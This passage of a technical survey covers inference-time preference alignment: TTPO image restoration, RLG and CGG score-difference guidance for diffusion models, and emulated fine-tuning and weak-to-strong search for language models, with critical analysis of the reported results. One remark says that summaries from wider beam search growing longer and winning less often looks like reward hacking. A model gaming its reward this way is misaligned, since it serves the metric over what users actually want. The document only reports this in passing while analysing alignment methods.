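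JPEG compression is also a poor choice of test, because shortening the winner's noise could reduce the file size on its own. A simple control would pick one of the two noises at random and label it the winner for all 50 iterations. If the file of its image shrank about as much as in the original experiment, the preferences would have contributed little. A second test could reward large files instead. If the update always smooths the winner, each winner's file would shrink until the other image replaced it as the winner, and the search would make little progress.

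## Image restoration guided by pairs made during sampling

MIRA-DPO uses only the label of a preference pair, but TTPO (test-time preference optimisation) also uses the images. It pulls an unfinished image towards the winner and pushes it away from the loser. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) designed TTPO to recover clean pictures from noisy, dark, rain-streaked or low-resolution ones, and describe it in *Test-Time Preference Optimization for Image Restoration*. During sampling, TTPO makes both images in the pair from the picture that the user wants to restore.

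DPO is difficult to apply to image restoration. Many restoration models are deterministic, so they have no output probabilities to raise or lower. Li and colleagues also found no public preference pairs for the task. TTPO needs only the restoration model's finished output, which a separate frozen diffusion model then revises.

### Why accuracy and preference disagree

PSNR, a standard measure of accuracy, compares a restoration with the clean original pixel by pixel, and higher values are better. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals $10\log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$, where MSE is the mean squared error.

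Suppose the original has a black pixel (0) next to a white one (1), and the low-resolution input merges them into one grey pixel (0.5). The input doesn't show which pixel was black. Painting both pixels grey gives an MSE of 0.25 and a PSNR of 6.0 dB. Guessing the order is perfect half the time and wrong on both pixels otherwise, so the average MSE is 0.5, which corresponds to a PSNR of 3.0 dB. The grey pair therefore scores better than a sharp guess does on average. Both possible guesses and the grey pair match the input exactly, so an output can match the input without matching the original.

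Blau and Michaeli, in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), argue that such a trade-off exists for every measure of distortion. For squared error, *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the lowest possible error when the distribution of restored images lies within a distance $P$ of the distribution of natural ones:

$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2.$$

Here $D^*$ is the lowest error that any restoration can achieve, and $P^*$ is the distance between restorations with that error and natural images. By the definition of this distance, $P^{*2}$ is at most $D^*$. A restoration can therefore produce perfectly natural images with at most twice the minimum error, a loss of about 3 dB, as in the two-pixel example. A restoration model that has not reached this curve can still improve both error and naturalness.

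*RefReward-SR* (Song, Quan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often image-quality metrics agree with human preferences on enlarged low-resolution images. Annotators saw the input and ranked four restorations by consistency with it and by plausibility. PSNR agreed with their preferences only 41.8 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 84.7 per cent of the time. LPIPS, which compares a restoration with the original using the features of a neural network, reached 62.5 per cent. No-reference metrics, which rate a picture without using the original, did not clearly do better, with MUSIQ at 60.9 per cent and Q-Align at 54.9. *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation* (Su, Rocafort and Xue, 2025) also found that some quality metrics correlate only weakly, or even negatively, with human preference.

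### From one restoration to a preference pair

TTPO relies on no-reference metrics because a user with a damaged photograph has no clean original to compare it with. It makes the pair in three steps.

1. Convert the first restoration into a latent $x_0$, the compressed form in which the diffusion model works, and mix in noise: $x_s=(1-s)x_0+s\epsilon$. The model then removes the noise, inventing new texture as it does so.
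2. Repeat this with three frozen models (Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX) at five noise levels from 0.1 to 0.3. With the first restoration included, this gives 16 candidates.
3. Rate every candidate with MUSIQ, MANIQA and Q-Align, put the three ratings on a common scale and average them. The highest-rated candidate becomes the winner and the lowest-rated one the loser. A person can make this choice instead.

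The noise level limits how much the candidates can change. At $s=0.4$, Li and colleagues saw clear changes to the structure of the picture.

The researchers chose the three metrics by testing every trio from a list of six on 50 sets of candidates. A trio matched when it gave the same winner and loser as the researchers had chosen. The published counts imply that trios without CLIPIQA, the weakest metric, matched 93 per cent of the time, which is very high for choices among 16 similar images. In Song and colleagues' data, MUSIQ's top choice among only four images was people's favourite 40.5 per cent of the time, and Q-Align's was 35 per cent of the time. The candidates and instructions differed, but the gap is a reason not to treat the metrics as a substitute for the judgement of people in general.

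### How the pair steers the sampler

In the final stage, FLUX generates the image again from pure noise. At each step, it predicts a velocity $v_\theta$, the direction from noise towards a clean image, which gives a preview of the finished latent, $\hat x_0 = x_t + t\,v_\theta$. Write $w$, $l$ and $y$ for the latents of the winner, the loser and the first restoration, and $H$ and $L$ for filters that keep fine texture and coarse structure. The guidance uses two losses:

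$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\|H(\hat x_0)-H(l)\|_1-\beta\|H(\hat x_0)-H(w)\|_1\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}} = \|L(\hat x_0)-L(y)\|_2^2.$$

The first falls as the preview's texture moves closer to the winner's than to the loser's. The second keeps the coarse structure near the first restoration. The sampler's step from time $t$ to $t'$ is then

$$x_{t'} = x_t + (t-t')\,v_\theta(x_t,t) - g\,\nabla\big(\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}\big),$$

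with β = 1, $\alpha=0.5$ and $g=1000$. One line of the paper's derivation reverses the sign of the gradient, but this update lowers both losses. It treats $v_\theta$ as constant when taking the gradient, so it needs no derivative of the network, and the judge needs no gradient either.

The filters address a conflict between the losses. The loser often resembles the first restoration, so keeping all the detail of that restoration would also draw the image towards the loser. The timing of the losses follows the order in which a diffusion model forms an image. Only the structure loss acts from $t=1$ to 0.7, both losses act from 0.7 to 0.1, and only the pair loss acts after that.

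### Which part of DPO remains

TTPO keeps the logistic loss but uses distances between images instead of log-probabilities, so it computes no log-ratio. The loss pulls the sample toward the preferred image in the pair and pushes it away from the rejected one.

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}$ is still formally linked to DPO. A Laplace distribution centred on the preview has a log-density of minus the L1 distance, plus a constant. Without the filters, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}$ is DPO's loss for that distribution with the reference model removed. But FLUX does not sample from that distribution, so lowering the loss does not optimise towards DPO's target distribution, and β no longer measures closeness to a reference model. The structure loss partly replaces the reference model by limiting changes to the coarse features of one image.

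The L1 distance also has a side effect, which is easiest to see for a single number without the filters. The pair moves the number only while it lies between the loser's value and the winner's. Suppose the loser's value is 1 and the winner's is 3. At 2, attraction and repulsion both push upwards. At 4, attraction pushes down and repulsion pushes up with equal force, so they cancel. They also cancel at 0, although the winner's value is higher. Squared distances would always push the number in the direction from the loser to the winner.

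Li and colleagues did not test the method with only the attraction to the winner, so their results don't show whether the loser helps.

### Ratings before and after

The main tests covered 12 combinations of a restoration model and a task: removing noise, removing rain, enlarging images or brightening dark ones. By a count of the published results, TTPO improved on the first restoration in 34 of 36 comparisons on the three metrics used to select the pair, but in only 20 of 36 on three other no-reference metrics. Of these, LIQE improved in ten of the 12 combinations, and NIQE and CLIPIQA in five each. In seven combinations, the losers had a better average NIQE score than the winners, so selecting with a different metric might have reversed many of the pairs.

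The ablation on denoised photographs separates the effect of the pair from that of regenerating the image with FLUX.

| Image | MUSIQ | MANIQA | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| First restoration | 73.79 | 0.457 | 3.98 |
| FLUX with the structure loss only | 73.44 | 0.470 | 4.18 |
| Both losses, without filters or timing | 73.90 | 0.480 | 4.24 |
| Both losses with filters | 74.10 | 0.486 | 4.24 |
| Both losses with timing | 74.05 | 0.484 | 4.26 |
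| Full TTPO | 74.24 | 0.491 | 4.32 |
| Winner of the pair | 73.82 | 0.483 | 4.37 |

More than half of the gain in Q-Align and about two fifths of the gain in MANIQA came without any preference information. Adding the pair loss improved all three ratings further.

The winner is a best-of-16 result, and returning it would make the final stage unnecessary. Across the 12 combinations, the winner scored higher than TTPO's output in 26 of 36 comparisons on the selection metrics. Li and colleagues decide against returning the winner because winners can alter the structure of the picture, for example by shifting a door. That is a good reason for the final stage, but they give only visual examples and do not measure how much structure each image preserves.

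Changing $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 made almost no difference. Raising $g$ to 3,000 brought MUSIQ below its value for the first restoration, as did using 28 sampling steps instead of 50. Doubling the steps from 50 to 100 brought little gain.

Eight researchers in image processing also chose pairs by hand for eight photographs. Each compared all six candidates two at a time, and the images chosen most and least often became the winner and loser. The same people then judged the results. Images guided by their pairs won most comparisons against the first restorations and about half against images guided by the metrics' pairs. Li and colleagues take the even split as evidence that the metrics match human preference well. With 64 comparisons, the margin of error is about plus or minus 12 percentage points, even if all the judgements are independent. An even split could also mean that the final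 image depends only weakly on which pair guides it. The study included random and reversed pairs, which could show whether this is so, but the paper does not discuss those results.

TTPO took 45 seconds with FLUX in the final stage and 26 seconds with Stable Diffusion 3. These times come from a comparison of final-stage models and may not include the time spent making the candidates. If each edit runs only its share $s$ of the 50 steps, as is usual, the five edits from one model take 50 steps in total. Making all the candidates would then take about as much computation as one full run of each of the three models.

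### Faithfulness to the input

TTPO does not use the degraded input after the first restoration. Every candidate is an edit of that restoration, the metrics rate each candidate alone, and neither loss uses the input. If the restoration model turned a blurred 3 into an 8, TTPO could sharpen the 8 but would have no information to correct it. The structure loss does not protect fine detail either, and TTPO switches it off for the last steps.

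When the degradation is known, as in a standard enlargement test, one can check faithfulness by shrinking the result and comparing it with the input. Li and colleagues do not report this check. They also give no PSNR, SSIM (a measure of structural similarity) or LPIPS values, although test sets such as Kodak24 and RealSR supply clean originals. The loss in accuracy is therefore unknown.

Experiments that trained restoration models on similar ratings suggest that optimising for them could make images substantially less accurate. Song and colleagues combined three rewards: a judge that sees the input, a no-reference metric, and LPIPS measured against the original. When they removed the LPIPS reward, MUSIQ rose from 71.70 to 74.55 and Q-Align from 4.16 to 4.35, but LPIPS worsened from 0.320 to 0.403, well above the untrained model's 0.338. TTPO selects its pairs with MUSIQ and Q-Align, so those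 ratings could rise even if the image becomes less accurate.

In *DP²O-SR*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs made from the models' own outputs. They warn that no-reference metrics alone can encourage invented detail, and their reward gave half its weight to comparisons with the original image. On synthetic test images, PSNR still fell from 22.46 to 21.48 for the smaller of two models (about 25 per cent more squared error), but stayed level for the larger one. In Song and colleagues' tests on RealSR, the full reward raised PSNR slightly, from 24.42 to 24.68. Better ratings therefore need not reduce accuracy, but both teams had original images to compare against during training, and TTPO has none at sampling time.

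How much this matters depends on the use. *VARestorer* (2026) argues that when the input contains too little information, realistic texture serves practical needs better than strict accuracy. That is reasonable for a holiday photograph, but not for a number plate, where a plausible but wrong digit is worse than a blurred one.

A modest improvement would be to choose the pair with a judge that is given the input. Song and colleagues' judge agreed with people 85.0 per cent of the time, and TTPO could use it without changing the guidance. A loss that compares the preview with the input would be a larger improvement, but it requires a model of the degradation. User studies could also ask about faithfulness directly. *Recovering What Matters, Transferring Only What Is Reliable* (2026) asked participants which restoration they preferred and, separately, with the original in view, which was closer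 to it.

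## Guiding a diffusion model with the difference between two others

TTPO steers a sampler with two images, a winner and a loser. A diffusion model already trained on preference pairs and its reference model can fill the same roles. Subtracting the reference model's score from the tuned model's gives a direction of improvement at every sampling step. A sampler can follow that direction further than the tuned model does, or less far, without changing either model's weights.

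### A reward gradient at every noise level

To rate a noisy image, Demon and DOIT first have to complete it or predict the finished result. A tuned diffusion model makes that step unnecessary. Write $p_{\theta,t}$ and $p_{\text{ref},t}$ for the densities of noisy images at noise level $t$ under the tuned model and its reference. The implicit reward, which DPO defines for finished outputs, extends naturally to noisy images:

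$$R_t(x_t) = \beta\log\frac{p_{\theta,t}(x_t)}{p_{\text{ref},t}(x_t)}.$$

Neither density is practical to compute, but the gradient needs only the two scores:

$$\nabla R_t(x_t) = \beta\,\big(s_\theta(x_t,t)-s_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\big).$$

Each network estimates its own score anyway, so this gradient requires no reward model, no preview and no backpropagation.

If the tuned model samples exactly from DPO's target distribution, $R_t$ also has a direct meaning. Up to a constant, it equals

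$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\,\big|\,x_t\big],$$

where the average runs over the finished images $x_0$ that the reference model could still make from $x_t$. DOIT estimates the gradient of the same quantity during sampling, whereas here training has already stored the answer in the tuned model's weights.

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, had earlier interpreted a score difference as the gradient of a relative reward between two models. They proved that, under mild conditions, adding this difference to the first model's sampling process is the only way to reproduce the second model's process exactly. They also noted that real networks only approximate scores, so their difference may not be the gradient of any function. They therefore trained a separate network whose gradient came as close to the difference as possible.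 When the two models were Stable Diffusion and a safer version of it, this network gave lower rewards to harmful images. Guidance can skip this training because it uses only the difference.

### RLG changes β after training

Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, turn the gradient into a sampling method called Reinforcement Learning Guidance (RLG). It adds a multiple of the score difference to the reference model's score:

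$$s_\omega = s_{\text{ref}}+\omega\,(s_\theta-s_{\text{ref}}) = (1-\omega)\,s_{\text{ref}}+\omega\,s_\theta.$$

For finished images, this is the score of a distribution proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}^{1-\omega}\,p_\theta^{\omega}$. Substituting DPO's target for $p_\theta$ gives

$$p_{\text{ref}}^{1-\omega}\big(p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\big)^{\omega} = p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\omega r/\beta},$$

which is the target for a new value of β, namely $\beta/\omega$. At $\omega=0$ the sampler uses the reference model alone, and at $\omega=1$ the tuned model alone. Values in between weaken the preference, as if the developer had trained with a larger β. Values above 1 strengthen it beyond what training achieved. A negative $\omega$ reverses it, steering towards images that the tuned model has become less likely to produce.

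In the three-output example, combining the target for β = 1 with the reference probabilities at $\omega=2$ gives the target for β = 0.5, which raises C's probability from 0.34 to 0.66.

Jin and colleagues tested RLG on models that other teams had tuned and released. One was a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, tuned to write requested words correctly in its images. They measured accuracy by running text-recognition software on the images and comparing its output with the requested words.

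| ω | Text accuracy (%) | Aesthetic rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 54.3 | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 78.5 | 5.28 |
| 1 (tuned) | 88.6 | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 91.0 | 5.13 |
| 2.8 | 93.0 | 5.00 |

Jin and colleagues describe the loss of aesthetic quality above $\omega=1$ as minor, but it is as large as the loss from tuning, which raised accuracy by 34 points, compared with 4 from increasing $\omega$. On GenEval, a benchmark for prompts that specify objects, colours, counts and positions, RLG at $\omega=1.4$ raised another tuned model's score from 93.2 to 94.4 per cent. The untuned model scored 64.4 per cent.

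Results on general preference varied by model. With Stable Diffusion v1.5 tuned by DPO, RLG's image had a higher PickScore than the tuned model's for 61 per cent of prompts. With an SDXL model tuned by a stepwise variant of DPO, the best figure was 55 per cent. The figure reached 75 per cent for a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that had been trained with PickScore as its reward, but only 54 per cent when ImageReward was used for the comparison.

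RLG evaluates two networks per step, so it takes about as much compute as drawing two images from the tuned model. The image with the higher PickScore of those two would beat a third independent draw two times in three, and only the 75 per cent result exceeds that. But RLG has the advantage of needing no reward model during sampling.

The $\beta/\omega$ interpretation also assumes that training reached DPO's target. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for their Stable Diffusion 3.5 models, which were trained with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. GRPO's optimum has a different form, so for those models $\omega$ is only a strength setting.

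### CGG subtracts models with unwanted traits

*Diffusion Blend* (2025) extends the idea to several rewards by mixing models that a developer has tuned separately for each reward. The user chooses the weights and the regularisation strength, and one variant prevents sampling time from growing in proportion to the number of models. But RLG and *Diffusion Blend* always subtract the reference model, which is also their starting point. Lu, Lu and colleagues argue in *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2026) that such methods can only amplify traits that a tuned model has already learned.

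Their own method, Contrastive Gradient Guidance (CGG), makes use of the fact that bad examples are often easier to find. Many public models have a strong anime style, for instance, while a model that reliably avoids one trait and leaves everything else alone is rare. For each preference $i$, the user picks a favoured model $\rho_i$ and an unfavoured model $\kappa_i$. A third model, the anchor, keeps the images natural. The reward for a pair is the log-ratio

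$$r_i(c,x)=\log\rho_i(x\mid c)-\log\kappa_i(x\mid c),$$

and the objective weights the rewards by scales $\gamma_i$:

$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\sum_i\gamma_i\,r_i(c,x)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_{\text{anc}}\big).$$

This is DPO's objective with β = 1, several rewards and the anchor as the reference model. The same argument as before gives the optimum

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{p_{\text{anc}}(x\mid c)}{Z(c)}\prod_i\left(\frac{\rho_i(x\mid c)}{\kappa_i(x\mid c)}\right)^{\gamma_i}.$$

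To sample, CGG replaces each density by the corresponding model's score at the current noise level:

$$s_{\text{CGG}} = s_{\text{anc}}+\sum_i\gamma_i\,(s_{\rho_i}-s_{\kappa_i}).$$

If there is only one pair, and the reference model is both the anchor and the unfavoured model, this reduces to RLG with $\omega=\gamma_1$. A log-ratio reflects judges' preferences only if preference training produced the favoured model from the unfavoured one. For other pairs, it only measures how much more likely one model is than the other to produce an image.

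The optimum exists only if $Z$ is finite, and subtracting a narrow model can make it infinite. Suppose the anchor and the favoured model are the same Gaussian with variance 1, and the unfavoured model is a Gaussian with the same mean but variance 0.5. At $\gamma=1$, the product is flat, so it cannot be normalised into a probability distribution. Style models may well be narrow, since they produce a limited kind of image. Lu and colleagues assume that $Z$ is finite and test how quality changes as $\gamma$ grows.

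Subtracting a model can preserve qualities of an image that a negative prompt, which lists what to avoid, may change. In one experiment, the prompts explicitly asked for the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli, and CGG subtracted a public Ghibli-style model from SDXL. CGG and a negative prompt removed the same amount of style, but CGG kept the images as illustrations while the negative prompt turned them into something closer to photographs. The result comes from only 12 prompts, and with a van Gogh model neither method pushed the images towards photography.

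Ordinary supervised training on preference pairs can also produce both models, without DPO. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of SDXL on preferred images and another on rejected ones. Adding the difference between the two copies' scores to SDXL's own score gave an average PickScore of 22.43, against 22.41 for the DPO-tuned model and 22.11 for plain SDXL.

For guidance with the DPO-tuned model and SDXL, the team chose $\gamma=0.75$ using validation prompts, on which PickScore rose and then fell as the scale increased. In theory, this scale should give a weaker preference than the tuned model itself, yet the mixture had a slightly higher PickScore, at 22.48. The tuned model had evidently not reached the best trade-off for PickScore.

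### Noising and composing do not commute

Even with perfect scores, these rules generally do not sample from their target distributions. To sample from $p^*$, a sampler needs the score of $p^*$ after adding noise. CGG and RLG instead add noise to each model's distribution before combining the results. This gives a different answer because adding Gaussian noise blurs a density, and blurring a product of densities is not the same as blurring each density and then multiplying.

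A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the reference model be a Gaussian with variance 1 and the tuned model a Gaussian with variance 0.6, both with mean zero, and set $\omega=2$. Multiplying Gaussian densities adds their precisions (one divided by the variance), and raising a density to a power multiplies its precision by that power. The intended distribution therefore has precision

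$$\frac{2}{0.6}-\frac{1}{1}=2.33,$$

which is a variance of 0.43. Adding noise with variance 1 makes it 1.43. In the other order, the noise first raises the variances of the two models to 2 and 1.6. Combining them then gives precision

$$\frac{2}{1.6}-\frac{1}{2}=0.75,$$

which is a variance of 1.33. At this noise level, the sampler follows the score of a distribution that is too narrow.

These errors do not cancel over the whole run. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solved a similar Gaussian case exactly for classifier-free guidance, which uses the same formula with prompted and unprompted scores. With the numbers above, their approach gives a final variance of 0.36 for a deterministic sampler and 0.39 for a stochastic one, instead of the intended 0.43. The deterministic result matches what an exact method would give at $\omega\approx2.7$,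 so the user gets a stronger preference than requested. The error is smaller when $\omega$ is between 0 and 1. At $\omega=0.5$, the deterministic sampler gives a variance of 0.77 instead of 0.75.

The cause is uncertainty about how a noisy image will turn out. For a target with $\beta/\omega$, the correct guidance comes from the average of $e^{\omega r/\beta}$ over the possible finished images. The rule instead raises the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ to the power $\omega$. Suppose $\beta=1$, $\omega=2$ and a noisy image is equally likely to end with a reward of 0 or 2. The log of the correct average is 3.32, but the rule gives 2.87, which is the value for an image certain to end with a reward of 1.43. So the rule undervalues images that could still turn out very good or bad. The two values agree when $\omega=1$ or when the noisy image already determines the reward, as it nearly does late in sampling.

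Jin and colleagues checked their theory on a one-dimensional model with two clusters, and the samples closely matched the predicted distributions. But they used a linear reward, which moves each cluster and changes its share of the samples but not its width, so their test leaves out the change in width that causes the error above. For a single Gaussian with a linear reward, the rule is exact.

Extra sampling steps can reduce the mismatch. Bradley and Nakkiran show that, in the limit of small steps, a stochastic guided sampler already alternates between two moves. In RLG, these are a deterministic step with the tuned model, then a random correction step towards the mixture with strength $2\omega-1$. More correction steps at each noise level would bring samples closer to that level's mixture, and at zero noise the mixture with strength $\omega$ is the intended distribution. Lu and colleagues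 mention such corrections but leave them for future work.

### Five preferences at once

CGG's main test combines five pairs of models on SDXL, all with $\gamma=1$, for 500 prompts. Two pairs set models tuned by DPO on different preference data against plain SDXL, and a third sets a model tuned for safety against it. The fourth steers towards a model trained on reddened images and away from one trained on images with less red. The fifth steers towards RealVisXL, a public model for realistic photographs, and away from the anime model Animagine.

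In the results below, safety is the share of images that a sexual-content detector does not flag. Redness is a colour statistic from 1 to 10. Realness measures whether an image-text model matches the image more closely to "a realistic photograph" or "an anime illustration" of the prompt.

| Method | PickScore | Safety | ImageReward | Redness | Realness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SDXL | 22.114 | 0.958 | 0.857 | 5.912 | 3.504 |
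| DPO, Pick-a-Pic data | 22.405 | 0.932 | 0.871 | 5.581 | 3.063 |
| Safety-tuned model | 22.017 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 5.901 | 0.232 |
| DPO, ImageReward data | 22.079 | 0.956 | 0.834 | 5.737 | 3.065 |
| Red-tuned model | 21.954 | 0.968 | 0.778 | 7.321 | 2.789 |
| RealVisXL | 22.681 | 0.930 | 1.140 | 5.588 | 5.725 |
| Merged weights | 22.183 | 0.937 | 1.149 | 6.503 | 2.368 |
| FK Steering | 22.258 | 0.958 | 1.056 | 5.875 | 3.764 |
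| CGG | 22.475 | 0.974 | 1.210 | 5.938 | 4.117 |

CGG is the only method that improves on plain SDXL on all five measures, which supports the claim that it gives a balanced result. However, the safety gain is only eight images out of 500, and redness rises by only 0.03, compared with 1.41 for the red-tuned model alone. Equal scales do not give the pairs equal influence. The score differences for safety and realism were more than twice as large as the one for red, so they may have outweighed it.

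Lu and colleagues repeated the CGG run on another machine, and all five averages again exceeded plain SDXL's. CGG's image scored higher on 79 per cent of prompts for ImageReward, 73 per cent for PickScore, 55 per cent for redness and 53 per cent for realness. The realness figure is within the margin of error of an even split. The average gains in redness and realness come from a limited number of prompts.

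FK Steering runs several partly finished images side by side and uses rewards to decide which to continue. CGG had a better average than FK Steering on every measure. Its advantage over merged weights is less clear. Merging adds the weight changes from all five tuned models to one copy of SDXL, so each sampling step takes no more computation than usual. Adding them at full strength may distort the network, and Lu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts on the first 200 prompts. At 30 per cent strength, the merged model came within 0.02 of CGG on PickScore and ImageReward and within 0.01 on safety. It was less red (5.81 against 6.44) but more realistic (3.54 against 2.58).

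CGG's scores on those 200 prompts imply that its realness averaged about 5.1 on the other 300, twice as high as on the 200, and its redness only 5.6. The full-strength merged model scored almost the same on both groups, so a difference between the prompts probably does not explain the gap, and Lu and colleagues offer no other explanation. Until the gap is explained, the results do not establish that CGG beats a carefully scaled merge.

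### The cost of sampling and the training behind it

RLG needs two model evaluations per step. CGG needs one for each distinct model, including the anchor, so the five pairs require eight. If the sampler also uses classifier-free guidance, each evaluation takes two passes through the network. On one H100 GPU, an image took 3.2 seconds with plain SDXL and 24.9 seconds with five-pair CGG, and peak memory rose from 11.5 to 45.7 GB. FK Steering, with four images and a single reward, was slower than five-pair CGG at 43.6 seconds but used less memory at 29.5 GB. A user could instead use the same computation as CGG to draw about eight images from one model and choose among them, but the table doesn't include that comparison.

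All the models must also share a latent space, a noise schedule and a way of receiving prompts. The user must be able to read their scores at every step, which rules out a generator behind an API that returns only finished images.

More importantly, RLG and CGG still need somebody to train the tuned models. Anyone who has the tuned model can also run it alone, with half the compute that RLG uses. Running the second model as well is worthwhile for a user who wants to adjust the strength of a preference, combine several preferences or subtract an unwanted trait.

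Training also lets these methods work with black-box rewards. Jin and colleagues used two models tuned to produce small or large JPEG files with DDPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs only the file size, not its gradient. The model for small files produced files 45 per cent the size of the reference model's, and RLG with $\omega=1.6$ reduced this to 18 per cent without measuring any files during sampling. The model for large files reached 135 per cent alone, 143 per cent at $\omega=1.6$ and 137 per cent at $\omega=3$, so extrapolating further eventually stopped helping. These ratios do not measure how well the images still matched their prompts.

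If a reward will be used on thousands of images, one training run may take less compute than the hundreds of reward queries per image that Demon or DOIT can require. To use RLG with a new reward, such as one customer's taste, someone would first have to train a model on that customer's choices.

A smaller training job can sometimes provide the gradient. In *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026) attach a small trainable network to a frozen generator. The network takes the generator's internal features for a noisy image as input and learns to rank pairs of noisy images in the same order as a reward model ranks the clean versions. The gradient of its output then steers sampling, so no generator has to be tuned. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, this raised the score from HPSv3, a reward model trained on human preferences, from 8.55 to 10.70,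 while Demon reached 9.09 and DNO 8.85. With ImageReward as the goal, Demon scored 1.60 and this method 1.47.

The network learns only from rankings, which could in principle come from a file-size program or a person. However, the strength setting does not correspond to a value of β, because the sampler scales each correction to the size of its own step.

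## Decoding a language model with another model's implicit reward

RLG steers a diffusion model with the difference between two models' scores. The equivalent for a language model is the difference between two models' token log-probabilities, and those two models can be much smaller than the one they steer. A developer with enough compute to run DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model but not on a 70-billion-parameter one can tune the small model and, at every token, add the resulting change in log-probabilities to those of the large, frozen model.

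### One decoding step

Write $\pi_L$ for the large frozen model, $\pi_0$ for the small model before tuning and $\pi_1$ for the small model after it. With $s$ for the prompt and the text so far, the sampler gives each possible next token $v$ the log-probability

$$\log\pi(v\mid s)=\log\pi_L(v\mid s)+w\,\big[\log\pi_1(v\mid s)-\log\pi_0(v\mid s)\big]-\log Z(s),$$

where $w$ sets the strength and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If DPO produced the small tuned model, β times the bracket is that model's implicit reward for the token. Setting $w=1$ keeps the β from training, and other values aim at $\beta/w$, as $\omega$ does in RLG.

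Suppose the prompt asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat, the vocabulary has three words, and $w=1$.

| Word | Large model | Small, before tuning | Small, after tuning | Ratio, after to before | Large model × ratio | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| no | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| maybe | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

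The products add up to $Z=1.10$. "Maybe" is the most likely word under the small tuned model, but "no" is the most likely in the combination, because the combination uses only the change from tuning and the large model already gave "no" a higher probability than "maybe". Raising $w$ to 2 squares the ratios, and the probabilities become 0.08, 0.42 and 0.50.

### From emulated fine-tuning to weak-to-strong search

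Mitchell and colleagues introduced this sum in 2023 and called it emulated fine-tuning. To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, they took the two parts of the sum from models of different sizes. A larger pretrained model mostly made answers more factual, while fine-tuning at a larger scale mostly made them more helpful.

Proxy-tuning, which Liu, Han and colleagues published in early 2024, adds logits instead of log-probabilities. The result is the same, because the two differ only by a constant at each step, which the softmax removes. The small model doesn't have to be tuned on preferences and could be tuned on computer code instead. In the main test, using two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to steer the 70-billion-parameter base model closed 88 per cent of the gap between that base model and its official chat version, on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and safety.

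Decoding-time realignment, also from 2024, uses a tuned model and its own reference model, so it needs no large third model. A developer can use it to try many values of β, then train only at the best one.

Weak-to-strong search (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) selects among the large model's continuations without changing its token probabilities. The large model generates several continuations of a few tokens each, the sampler keeps those with the highest log-ratio under the small pair, and the process repeats. If each continuation is a full answer, this is best-of-N. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests, the search raised Llama 3 70B Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4 to 37.9 per cent, after a correction for the judge's bias towards long answers. The small models alone reached about 10 per cent, so a model can apparently help choose between answers that it could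 not have written.

### Log-ratios as token-level advantages

DPO learns from comparisons of complete answers, so it isn't obvious that the log-ratio of a single token means anything. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that it does. Suppose the judge rewards only the finished answer $y$, and define the value of an unfinished text as

$$V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,s\big],$$

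where the average runs over the untuned model's possible completions. If training reaches DPO's target, then

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_1(v\mid s)}{\pi_0(v\mid s)}=V(s,v)-V(s),$$

with the reward itself in place of $V(s,v)$ for the last token. Reinforcement learning calls this difference an advantage. It measures how much the token improves or worsens the prospects of the answer. Over several tokens the intermediate values cancel, so the log-ratio of an unfinished answer gives its current value minus the value of the bare prompt. That is why weak-to-strong search can rank drafts before they end.

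Many ways of dividing a reward among tokens produce the same preferences between whole answers, so the comparisons alone don't determine this division of credit. DPO always fits the division made of advantages. Rafailov and colleagues illustrated the result with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model changed noticeably at both errors and stayed similar for the other tokens. The example is only qualitative, and they call for a larger study.

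They also tested beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones. With a DPO-trained model, this amounts to searching for answers whose reward is high after subtracting the KL penalty. Five beams improved the win rate of the summaries by 10 to 15 per cent over one beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often, which looks like reward hacking.

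### When combining token by token is exact

The values in the formula describe how well the small untuned model would finish a text. A larger model may finish the same text much better, and the token-by-token rule can't account for this.

Suppose the prompt asks for 6 × 7 and every answer has two tokens. The first is "It's" or "Sorry". After "It's" comes 42 or 41, and after "Sorry" comes a full stop. The small model, before and after tuning, and the large frozen model all begin with "It's" half the time. After "It's", the small model chooses 42 50 per cent of the time before tuning and 80 per cent after, while the large model chooses it 90 per cent of the time. The whole-answer target is the large model's probability for each complete answer, multiplied by the ratio of the tuned small model's probability to the untuned one's, and normalised once over all answers.

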